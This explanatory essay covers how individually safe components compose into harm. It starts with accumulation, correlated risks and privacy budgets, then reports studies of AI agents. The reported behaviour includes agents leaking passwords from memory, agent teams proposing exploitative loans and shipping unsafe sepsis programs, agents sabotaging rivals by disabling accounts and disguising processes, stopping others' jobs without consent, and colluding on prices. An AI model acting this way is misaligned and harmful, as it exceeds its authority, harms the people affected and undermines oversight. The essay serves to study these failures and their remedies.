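Small effects that accumulate can do harm in any order, because the harm depends on how much has built up. In the AWS outage, by contrast, the same actions would have been safe in a different order.

### A model of accumulation

A simple equation describes the build-up:

x(t+1) = (1 − λ)·x(t) + u(t)

Here, x is the accumulated effect, u the new effect at each step, and λ the share of the old effect that fades before the next step. Suppose a gas heater adds 1 part per million (ppm) of carbon monoxide to a room each minute and ventilation replaces 1% of the air each minute, so u = 1 and λ = 0.01. The concentration stops rising when ventilation removes as much carbon monoxide each minute as the heater adds. At that point λ·x = u, so x = u/λ = 100 ppm. In a sealed room λ is 0, and the concentration rises for as long as the heater runs.

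| Minutes | 10% of air replaced per minute | 1% replaced | None replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 ppm | 9.6 ppm | 10 ppm |
| 100 | 10 ppm | 63 ppm | 100 ppm |
| 500 | 10 ppm | 99 ppm | 500 ppm |

After ten minutes the last two rooms are almost indistinguishable, although one will settle at 100 ppm and the other will never settle.

Limiting each step therefore does not usefully limit the total. If a rule lets each heater add up to 1 ppm a minute, one heater can still bring a room with 1% ventilation to 100 ppm, or a sealed room to any level. To keep N heaters below a total limit L, the rule would have to require N·u ≤ λ·L. With the same ventilation and an illustrative limit of 50 ppm, one heater that adds 0.4 ppm a minute brings the room to a steady 40 ppm, which is safe, but two bring it to 80 ppm. Unlike with the extractor fans, adding the separate effects gives the right answer here.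 But the maker of a heater, like the maker of a fan, cannot know what else is in the room or how well the room is ventilated.

The equation assumes that a constant share of the total fades in each period. A queue of requests behaves differently, because a computer can clear only a limited number per minute. The queue stays short while requests arrive more slowly than the computer can clear them, and grows without limit once they arrive faster.

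### Small risks repeated many times

Risks add up even when nothing builds up physically. If each action has a probability p of causing harm and the actions are independent, the probability that all n of them go well is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one harm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each action independently has a 0.1% risk of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is 9.5% over 100 actions, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99.99% over 10,000. The chance is the same whether one device acts 1,000 times or 1,000 devices act once each.

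If the total risk over 1,000 actions must stay below 1%, each action can carry a risk of only about 0.001%. A tester would need roughly 300,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk per action is that low.

The total risk depends heavily on whether failures are independent. If the same hidden flaw causes either every action to fail or none, the total risk stays at 0.1%. For n actions that each fail with probability p, the total is at most n·p, whether or not the failures are independent. The risk per action can also change. If it rose steadily from 0.1% to 0.5% over the 1,000 actions and failures were independent, the total would be about 95%.

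### Three voltage dips within a minute

On 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid after a series of faults, although the utility's equipment had handled each fault correctly. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, reconstructs the event.

At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester, which protects a line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds, then tried to reconnect it three times from each end. The two ends made their first attempt together and the other two separately, so the line had six faults in 82 seconds, and the voltage dipped each time.

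| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length in milliseconds | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrester failed |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reconnected |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | End A reconnected |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | End B reconnected |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | End A reconnected |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | End B reconnected |

During the dips, the voltage near the data centres fell to between 25% and 40% of normal, but the six dips together lasted only about a third of a second.

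At most data centres, a single voltage dip has little lasting effect on the grid, because the equipment switches from batteries back to grid power soon after the voltage recovers. But at sites where the equipment counts dips, a third dip within a minute typically moves the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it to the grid by hand.

The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres. About 1,260 MW of this disconnected at the third voltage dip and stayed off for hours. Some sites have backup systems with a flywheel and a diesel engine, which usually need reconnecting by hand after even one dip. These may explain part of the remaining 240 MW or so.

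Both rules are sensible. Utilities retry because many faults, such as a branch touching a line, soon clear. Data centres presumably count dips because repeated ones suggest an unreliable supply, and their batteries can carry the load only briefly. But the retries produced the repeated dips that the counters were set to detect. In a test with one dip, a data centre would have returned to the grid as it should.

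The timing of the retries mattered as much as their number. The fifth dip came 60.4 seconds after the third, so the last two dips did not complete another group of three within a minute. If the utility had also waited a little over a minute between the second and third dips, and kept the later intervals the same, a counter with the typical setting would never have reached three. Counters that track dips over a longer period could still have disconnected their sites. NERC recommends that utilities consider such customers when they configure automatic reconnection.

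The event did little harm. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. The voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitors. NERC warns that reconnecting so much demand too quickly could cause further problems, and recommends that operators agree on limits with large customers in advance. The larger loss of July 2026 also followed repeated attempts to reconnect a line.

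### Measuring an accumulated loss of privacy

Privacy is unusual because engineers can measure each small loss and add the losses up. Published statistics can reveal a little about the people they describe, even if no single figure identifies anybody. Differential privacy limits what they reveal by adding random noise to the results. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset.

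A release has a privacy loss of at most ε (epsilon) if adding or removing one person's data makes any result at most e^ε times as likely. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so the result is weak evidence about that person.

Suppose an organisation makes two such releases with fresh noise each time. The probability of a pair of results is the product of the two probabilities, so the combined factor is at most e^ε · e^ε = e^(2ε). After k releases the factor is at most e^(kε), and the total privacy loss is at most kε. Fifty releases with a loss of at most 0.1 each can add up to a total loss of 5, or a factor of about 148. This is the accumulation model with λ = 0, since nobody can make the recipients forget what they have learned.

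Apple's early use of differential privacy limited the privacy loss from each item and each day, but not the total over time. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, examined the software and found a loss of 1 or 2 for each item sent. The loss from one computer could reach 16 a day across four kinds of data, including new words and emojis. Because this allowance was renewed daily with no lifetime limit, the loss could reach 480 in a 30-day month. That total assumes the worst case, in which somebody links all of a person's contributions. Apple said that it attached no identifiers and periodically deleted the data, which would make linking harder.

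### Shared and separate privacy budgets

Engineers cap the total privacy loss with a privacy budget. Before each release, a program checks that enough of the budget remains and deducts the new loss. The check and the deduction must happen as one step, to avoid a race like the one between the dishwasher and the dryer.

W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a draft web standard for measuring advertising, uses privacy budgets. The browser records which ads a person has seen. When the person buys something, the shop can request an encrypted report about the ads that preceded the purchase. An outside service combines many people's reports and adds noise before the shop sees any result. The browser keeps a separate budget for each shop and each week of ads. If a week's budget is too low, the browser leaves out that week's ads but still sends a valid report, so the shop cannot tell that they were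 left out.

Separate privacy budgets on each device do not limit their owner's total privacy loss. Suppose each browser limits the loss to a shop to 0.5 per week, and a customer signs in to the shop on a phone, a tablet and a laptop. The shop can link the three devices, so the customer's total loss can reach 1.5 in a week even though every browser stays within its limit. W3C acknowledges that a budget should ideally cover a person, but its draft gives each browser its own budget and makes coordination between browsers optional.

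Separate budgets for the companies that receive the results also fail, even if the companies never share data. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shoe shop and a hat shop that bid for the same advertising space. Each shop adjusts its bids based on its earlier results. The shoe shop's earlier results therefore affect which ads a person sees, and so the data behind the hat shop's results, but the hat shop's budget does not count this effect. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the privacy loss to one company is at least ε + n·ε′, where n is the number of other companies and ε′ is some positive amount.

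A budget shared by all the companies closes this gap because it counts everything that leaves the browser. In the paper's example, each company has a budget of 0.5 and the shared budget is 4. Two companies each request a report that uses 0.1, which leaves each with 0.4 and the shared budget with 3.8. With only separate budgets, 100 companies could together use up to 50.

Sharing the budget creates a new weakness, since anyone who exhausts it stops everyone else's measurements. With these numbers, an attacker who controls eight web domains could use it up during one visit, and honest shops would then receive empty reports. Tholoniat and colleagues therefore limit how much of the budget each site can use and how many new sites can take part after a single click. The draft standard has adopted their method.

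The two sources differ on which budget protects people. Tholoniat and colleagues treat only the shared budget as a privacy guarantee. W3C regards the separate budgets as the main protection, because a shared budget large enough for many sites protects too little. In the example, a loss of 4 corresponds to a factor of about 55, compared with 1.6 for a loss of 0.5. The separate budgets give a stronger guarantee than the shared budget, but theirs can fail, while the shared budget's is certain to hold.

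### AI agents that remember

Many AI agents store notes on past tasks and retrieve them later. No equivalent of ε measures how much risk each note adds, so researchers have to test agents as their memories grow.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's stored memories can cause harm without any attacker or harmful instructions. In one example, an agent read two authorised emails about severance payments to different employees, one of £15,000 and one of £25,000. It stored a summary that gave £15,000 to £25,000 as the range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which nobody had authorised.

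Counting failures over time would have been misleading. The researchers gave an agent 1,867 emails from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, and failures mounted even when the agent had no memory. The emails themselves became more numerous and more sensitive because the company was approaching collapse.

They therefore kept the test messages fixed and changed only the memory. They used Enron mailboxes and two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 messages each. After every 200 messages, they gave the agent the same 40 test messages, which it could not store. They counted a failure only if the agent was unsafe with its memory and safe without it, and had taken the unsafe content from the memory.

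They compared eight memory designs. In the simulated offices, the failure rate generally rose as the memory grew, reaching about 30% to 50% for designs that searched widely through old messages. The rate stayed flat, often between 10% and 20%, with a short-term memory, which keeps only the latest messages and so behaves as if λ were large. Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original text. Shuffling the stored messages substantially lowered the rate for one design but did not remove the upward trend, so the messages' content mattered more than their order.

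These percentages are much higher than an office should expect, because the researchers chose test messages that had already caused a failure with at least one design. On randomly chosen messages, the rates were lower but still rose. The AI model that judged the answers was also too strict. A hand check of 855 pairs of answers confirmed only 81 of the 161 memory failures it had flagged, and found none that it had missed.

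Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors do not depend on the size of the memory and so cannot explain the trend. This is plausible for most of the errors but perhaps not all, because the judge sometimes mistook a student's own records for somebody else's, and a larger memory contains more of those records. Automated judges can also be too lenient. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) report in *AgentAuditor* that such judges often fail to detect how small problems compound.

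A second experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues avoided this difficulty. They placed unique passwords in the files of programming agents, then searched the agents' answers, files and logs for those passwords. Before each of 20 tasks, they added up to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of routine notes from unrelated work to the agent's memory. The failure rate rose with the length of the notes in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's failure rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another, but that is only 2 and 6 tasks out of 20. No agent flagged the exposure.

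Harmless experience can also make agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models gather experience from harmless tasks only. All seven then carried out more harmful requests in each of three tests. For five of the models, the researchers also replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, to check whether a longer prompt alone could cause the change. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that each model carried out.

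| Model | Before | With experience | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the experience therefore mattered far more than its length. Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer two explanations for the leaked passwords. A long memory may draw attention away from safety instructions, or routine notes about settings and services may make handling passwords seem normal. The results in the table fit the second explanation better, though they come from different tasks.

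Zhao and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the experience showing agents how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Part of the change also comes from greater competence. In the household test, 39% of the cases in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from safe to unsafe occurred mainly because the experience had corrected the format of its answers, so a command that used to fail now worked.

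The agents did not regain their original safety as they gathered more experience, and in runs of more than 800 steps they continued to get worse. Retrieving more memories at a time also made them less safe. Experience of refusing harmful requests reduced the problem but also made the agents refuse some harmless requests.

A program can also check the retrieved memories before the agent answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that caught 97% of the failures in the medical practice and 98% in the registrar's office, but judging by its scores, roughly half of its alarms were false. After an alarm, the agent can leave out the suspect memories or answer without any memories, though its reply will be less informed.

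## Harm from teams of AI agents

An AI agent that behaves well alone can do harm as part of a team, even if it has no memory of past tasks. Agents in a team divide the work, send one another messages and adjust their plans to what the others do. They often run on the same AI model, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

It is less obvious what it means to check one of these agents alone, because an agent that only searches the web for its team does nothing harmful or useful while the others are idle. Researchers therefore usually give the whole task to a single agent that runs on the same model and compare its result with the team's. If the single agent does as much harm as the team, the fault lies in the model, and testing one agent would reveal it.

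### Splitting one goal into several

Dividing a task among agents means giving each agent its own goal, and these goals may not add up to the common one. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Two agents stand in adjoining rooms, and each has to reach a target in the other's room through a single doorway. The common goal is for both to arrive in as few steps as possible, but each agent prepares alone, and its own goal is only to reach its target by the shortest path. Either agent walks straight through when it is alone, but when both are present they reach the doorway at the same moment and block each other until time runs out after 30 steps.

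The researchers solved this by changing the agents' goals to include a larger penalty for crossing some squares. This gave the two agents paths of different lengths, and both then reached their targets in about 17 steps on average. The designers had to know about the doorway to do this, though neither agent had to know about the other.

Language-model agents receive their goals in words, so an agent that manages a team can leave something out when it passes goals on. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. Two involved writing software, and the other ten were requests to a consultancy, each modelled on a real case in which a US federal agency had taken action.

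The consultancy's agents had different roles and emailed one another, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and was told to imagine their discussion first. An AI model then scored each proposal from 0 to 1 for business value and for ethics, meaning how well it followed the published principles that the company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

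In one task, a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans, and its most profitable customers are poor people who keep refinancing. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target them and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. A team running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and sending them automatic refinancing offers. It also proposed paperwork to limit scrutiny from regulators. In a summary of the study, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

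Refusals score well on ethics, so the researchers also compared only the proposals that attempted the job. On the original scale of 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics with refusals included and 2.27 points higher without them. Crowdworkers, who were not specialists in ethics or law, judged 74 proposals and also rated the teams less ethical, at 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

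The agents' messages help to explain the difference. Agents with broad roles raised objections, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, seldom considered ethics. Some of the narrow agents ignored the objectors' emails and later stopped writing to them. In one software task, an agent that had developed a more balanced method itself still approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

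Teams also scored higher on business, so they might do more harm simply because they are more capable. The researchers repeated the tasks with Opus 4.5, a newer model. The table shows how the scores changed when a team did the tasks instead of a single agent.

| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten consultancy requests | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
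| Program for treating sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |

In the first two rows, the team's business advantage and its ethical shortfall disappeared together. At least in the consultancy, this looks more like a difference in willingness than in skill, because a proposal that turns down the client's request gets a low business score.

Skill mattered more in the sepsis task. Single agents running on Opus 4.5 mostly wrote a simple instruction for a language model, which by default treated every patient, a safe but very expensive approach. The teams more often added worked examples. With these, the program treated patients selectively but missed some who were ill.

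The gap between teams and single agents was large for Claude Sonnet 4 but appeared in only some scenarios for OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, so its failures are not collective harm. GPT-5-mini's teams often could not send a correctly formatted email.

### When nobody is responsible for the result

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that better training does not reliably close the gap, although the results for Opus 4.5 had suggested that it might. The tests, run in November 2026, covered five Claude models, four of them newer than Opus 4.5.

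The agents again worked on the sepsis task, in which they had to write a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Twenty-eight of the patients had it. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of the cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

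No program can treat every sepsis case and stay within the $100,000 budget. Discharging everyone would cost $50,000 and each treatment adds $3,500, so the budget covers 14 treatments, enough for half of the sepsis cases at best. The agents had to decide how far to favour lives over money.

Each team had a manager, which split the work into eight parts, and eight coders, which could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that limits misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task is therefore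 a poor predictor of its gap on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Psychologists have studied this effect among human bystanders since the 1960s. In these teams, every coder could finish its own part without anyone running the whole program on real patients. An agent that did run it and saw that it missed cases could ignore them, explain them away or leave them to another agent.

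The researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than the teams' programs. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they account for 84% of the original difference.

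That figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the difference. The researchers decided which runs used a team but not which agents tested their work, and agents that test may be more careful in other ways. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's outcome, which could have influenced what it reported, although it had to support every finding with a quotation.

In the news task, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap. Teams noticed harm in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task, so most of the gap must have another cause.

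Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Reviews by the manager, a fellow coder or a dedicated reviewer failed, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program also failed.

Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead had to make the finished program safe and could change anybody's code. This design worked best when the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements before dividing the work. The table shows each design's average gain in safety score over the basic team, in percentage points.

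| Design | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

In the sepsis task, a team with both remedies caught more cases than a single agent but also spent more, because catching more cases means treating more patients. The remedies therefore made the teams more cautious without making them better at both goals. In the news task, the remedies closed only about two thirds of the gap.

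These tasks force a sharper choice than most real work does. The news recommender had to list 50 articles from a set with only 45 honest ones, so a full list was at least 10% misinformation. The stated goal was 5% or less. Even the 50 most popular articles could not reach the required number of views. In a real company, somebody could relax an impossible target. The evidence also comes mainly from Claude models, and Anthropic employed or funded researchers on both studies.

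### One agent per person

The members of a company's team at least share a goal. When each agent serves a different person, there may be no common goal for anyone to divide. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared such teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. Their 77 scenarios covered four situations:

- Researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing that is too small for all their jobs.
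- Programmers want their changes merged into shared software before a deadline, but there is time to test only some of them.
- Patients need urgent appointments at a clinic that is already full.
- Friends or colleagues place a joint food order or book a trip together.

In the first two situations, the score is the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value. In the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients who get an appointment in time without any other patient permanently losing their appointment. The agents in these teams could message one another.

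| Situation | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The researchers chose requests that current models can handle individually, so the losses come from serving many people through separate agents. The teams achieved less than the coordinator, so greater capability cannot explain the losses.

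In the computing scenarios, many agents in large teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead, an agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others, raised the score at every team size. When the researchers told the lead to put the most valuable jobs first, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.

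Other agents, running on GPT and Qwen models, stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher. The score counts the total value of finished work, so it can rise even when an agent stops a job that someone needed.

In the joint orders and bookings, one person had a special request, such as eating early because of a medicine. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the teams did. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent could see it when ordering in only 47% to 67%. In the other runs, the agent acted on out-of-date information, like the slow worker in the AWS outage.

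When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed runs with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged. Letting only a lead place the order did no better than an unchanged rerun, although a lead had helped with the computing budget.

Besides being a single agent, the coordinator has the advantage of seeing everyone's information. In half of the clinic scenarios, the facts that made a patient's case urgent arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients whom Opus 5's teams failed in those scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, so missing information explains only part of the failure. For Sonnet 5's teams, the figure was only 47%.

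The researchers told the agents in the clinic to give urgent patients a same-day visit, act on what relatives reported and book before ending the call. These new instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. But the coordinator had not received the instructions, which might have helped it too.

In the clinic, Opus 5's teams did better when their agents could not message one another (81%) than when they could (70%), perhaps because the shared calendar and patient notes already contained most of the information they needed.

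Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more direct test of how groups lose information. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew showed that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models only 17% to 36% of the time. Each group had all the facts between its members, but its discussion settled on what everybody already knew.

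### Agents with conflicting tasks

The requests in these scenarios conflict over something scarce but leave room for compromise. Anthropic also tested agents whose tasks could not all succeed. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each task was ordinary, and sabotage was possible only because more than one agent was working.

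With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. Some disguised their own programs as another agent's.

Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. In many truces, the agents removed their harmful programs and asked a person to settle the matter. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting the others out or did not end at all.

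The most capable model was the best at making peace, but it still used force. Agents running on the two Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. The agents sabotaged each other because their tasks conflicted, and greater capability made the sabotage more effective.

Anthropic based the test on something it had seen in real use, but does not report how often it happens there. An organisation can also avoid the problem by not giving three agents incompatible tasks and full control of the same machine. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues argue in *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) that a simulation cannot support strong causal claims until researchers have compared it with data from real deployments.

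Paliskara and colleagues cite a real incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But an incident like this does not show whether each agent would have behaved safely alone.

### Many copies of one model

Agents running on the same model often make the same choice even when they have no reason to. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a program the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

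Identical choices do harm when agents share a limited resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system that could handle only a few at a time. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place about 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. One agent doing this would be a nuisance, but the others did the same, much as German solar inverters with the same threshold would all have switched off together.

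Shared errors also weaken safety checks. Suppose two reviewers each miss a fraction p of all problems, and let φ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The probability that both miss a problem is

p² + φ·p·(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of cases and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.86, both miss 8.7%, so the second reviewer catches very few of the cases the first one missed.

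*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured correlations of this size when one model played an advocate, a sceptic and an expert who judged whether evidence supported a claim. The advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.86 with the expert's and 0.52 with the sceptic's. In the example above, a correlation of 0.52 would still leave 5.6% of problems undetected. On two of the harder sets of questions, the sceptic's errors were more independent, so giving agents different roles can help a little.

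Using models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families can therefore overstate how diverse a system is.

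Some correlations between models' errors make the problem look worse than it is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because the models were forecasting the same events. If two forecasters both give an event a 50% chance and it happens, both are wrong by the same amount, even if 50% was the best possible forecast.

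### Pricing programs

Companies that compete on price normally undercut one another, which keeps prices down. If their pricing programs stop undercutting, customers pay more, even though nobody agreed to raise prices. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could reach high prices in a simulated market and punish a rival that cut its price. Fish and colleagues later found high prices among language-model agents that had no instruction to collude. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions substantially changed the prices.

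Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a similar market. When the agents could send private messages, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

High prices alone do not show that the agents are colluding. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts the rest. They tested for this by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to lower its price. If both agents charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that punishes will cut its own price in the next round, while a rival that follows a fixed rule will stay at 1.81.

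Simple learning programs punished a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices 1.3 times as much. Among nine language-model agents that had instructions but no special training, only one punished price cuts. Most of the others seemed to follow rules that ignored the market. For example, some changed their prices relative to the competitive level when the researchers multiplied every amount of money by ten, as if switching currencies.

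The distinction helps show whether the harm comes from one program or from how several interact. A program that overcharges whatever its rival does is already faulty on its own, and a test against one ordinary competitor would reveal it, but a program that keeps its price high only because rivals would punish a cut may pass that test and overcharge only among programs like itself. Tran and Yu also trained agents that reached the same profits in different ways, some by matching a rival's price cuts and others without responding to them, so prices and profits were not enough to tell the two kinds apart.

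It is unclear how easily instructions can prevent collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical agents that valued future profits kept prices high, and pairing different kinds of agents weakened the effect. A plain instruction not to collude brought prices down almost to cost. But Pierucci and colleagues describe other work in which such instructions could fail when collusion was profitable. In that work, rules that an outside system enforced as the agents traded did reduce collusion.

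## Conditions under which safe parts make a safe whole

Checking devices one at a time can help show that a group is safe, but only if each check establishes how the device behaves while the others are running. Engineers record this in a contract, which states how the device will behave under certain assumptions about its surroundings. For example, a water heater's contract might guarantee that its exhaust leaves through the flue, assuming that the house's fans never lower the indoor pressure by more than 5 Pa.

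Stating an assumption does not oblige anyone to make it true. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives the example of a designer who assumes that a computer's user never presses two keys at once. The computer cannot prevent this, so the designer's guarantee applies only if the user never does it. The heater cannot control the fans either, so something else in the house has to keep the pressure within the limit.

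### The assume-guarantee rule

Abadi and Lamport set out when separate contracts add up to a guarantee for the whole. For a group of devices, their rule has three conditions:

1. Each device keeps its guarantee as long as its assumptions hold.
2. The guarantees, together with known facts about the surroundings, make every device's assumptions true.
3. The guarantees together establish the invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach.

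A manufacturer can check on a test bench that a device meets its guarantee. To check whether the guarantees are compatible, an engineer has to consider the whole group, but can do so on paper without running the devices together.

In the AWS outage, the worker that deleted old plans could do so safely only if no other worker was installing one at that moment, but no worker guaranteed this.

Contracts also make it easier to replace a part. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines a new contract as a valid replacement for an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. A household can therefore swap a fan for one with a lower maximum flow without rechecking the rest of the house.

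### Why the reasoning is not circular

Suppose each fan has a controller that can limit the fan's flow only while the pressure drop is at most 5 Pa. The fans and the pressure then depend on each other. It looks circular to prove that each is safe by assuming the other is safe, and Abadi and Lamport acknowledge that such reasoning is not always valid.

Induction over time removes the circularity. At the start, all the fans are off and there is no pressure drop. If the pressure drop has stayed within 5 Pa so far, every controller can limit its fan's flow at the next step, and this keeps the pressure drop within 5 Pa at that step too. Every fan therefore stays within its limit, and the pressure drop within 5 Pa, at every step.

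This works only if each guarantee lasts at least one step longer than the assumption behind it, a requirement that *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) added. Otherwise the flow and the pressure could exceed their limits at the same instant without any fan violating its contract, because the assumption in each contract would no longer hold.

The argument also fails if the assumptions are about what must eventually happen. In an example similar to one of Abadi and Lamport's, two robots meet at a doorway, and each guarantees to go through eventually if the other eventually does. If each waits for the other, both keep their contracts and neither ever moves. Induction does not rule this out, because there is no first moment at which a robot has waited too long.

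Contracts against harm mostly avoid this problem, since harm is something that must never happen. But a device that does nothing can satisfy them. For example, a fan that never runs meets any limit on pressure. A useful contract therefore also states what the device must achieve, such as a minimum level of ventilation.

Maier proves in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that any circular rule of this kind that never approves an unsafe system must fail to prove some safe systems safe. Splitting a proof into parts can also make it harder, as Lamport suggested in the title of a later paper, *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*.

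### Dividing the pressure limit among the fans

One fan unit is the flow that lowers the pressure by 1 Pa in the house with the extractor fans. The 5 Pa limit allows a total flow of 5^0.65, or about 2.85 units. With equal shares, three fans can extract up to 0.95 units each, and four can extract up to 0.71 each. If every fan is guaranteed to stay within its share, the house is safe whichever fans are running.

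| Situation | Pressure drop with all fans at 0.71 units | Safe share per fan |
|---|---|---|
| Four fans | 5.0 Pa | 0.71 units |
| A fifth fan arrives | 7.0 Pa | 0.57 units |
| Four fans, but sealing a window cuts the leakage by a fifth | 7.0 Pa | 0.57 units |

Every fan meets its contract in all three rows. When the fifth fan arrives, the guarantees add up to more than the limit, so somebody has to divide the limit among the fans again. When the residents seal the draughty window, which few people would think of as part of a safety system, the fans stay the same but the house lets in less air than the calculation assumed.

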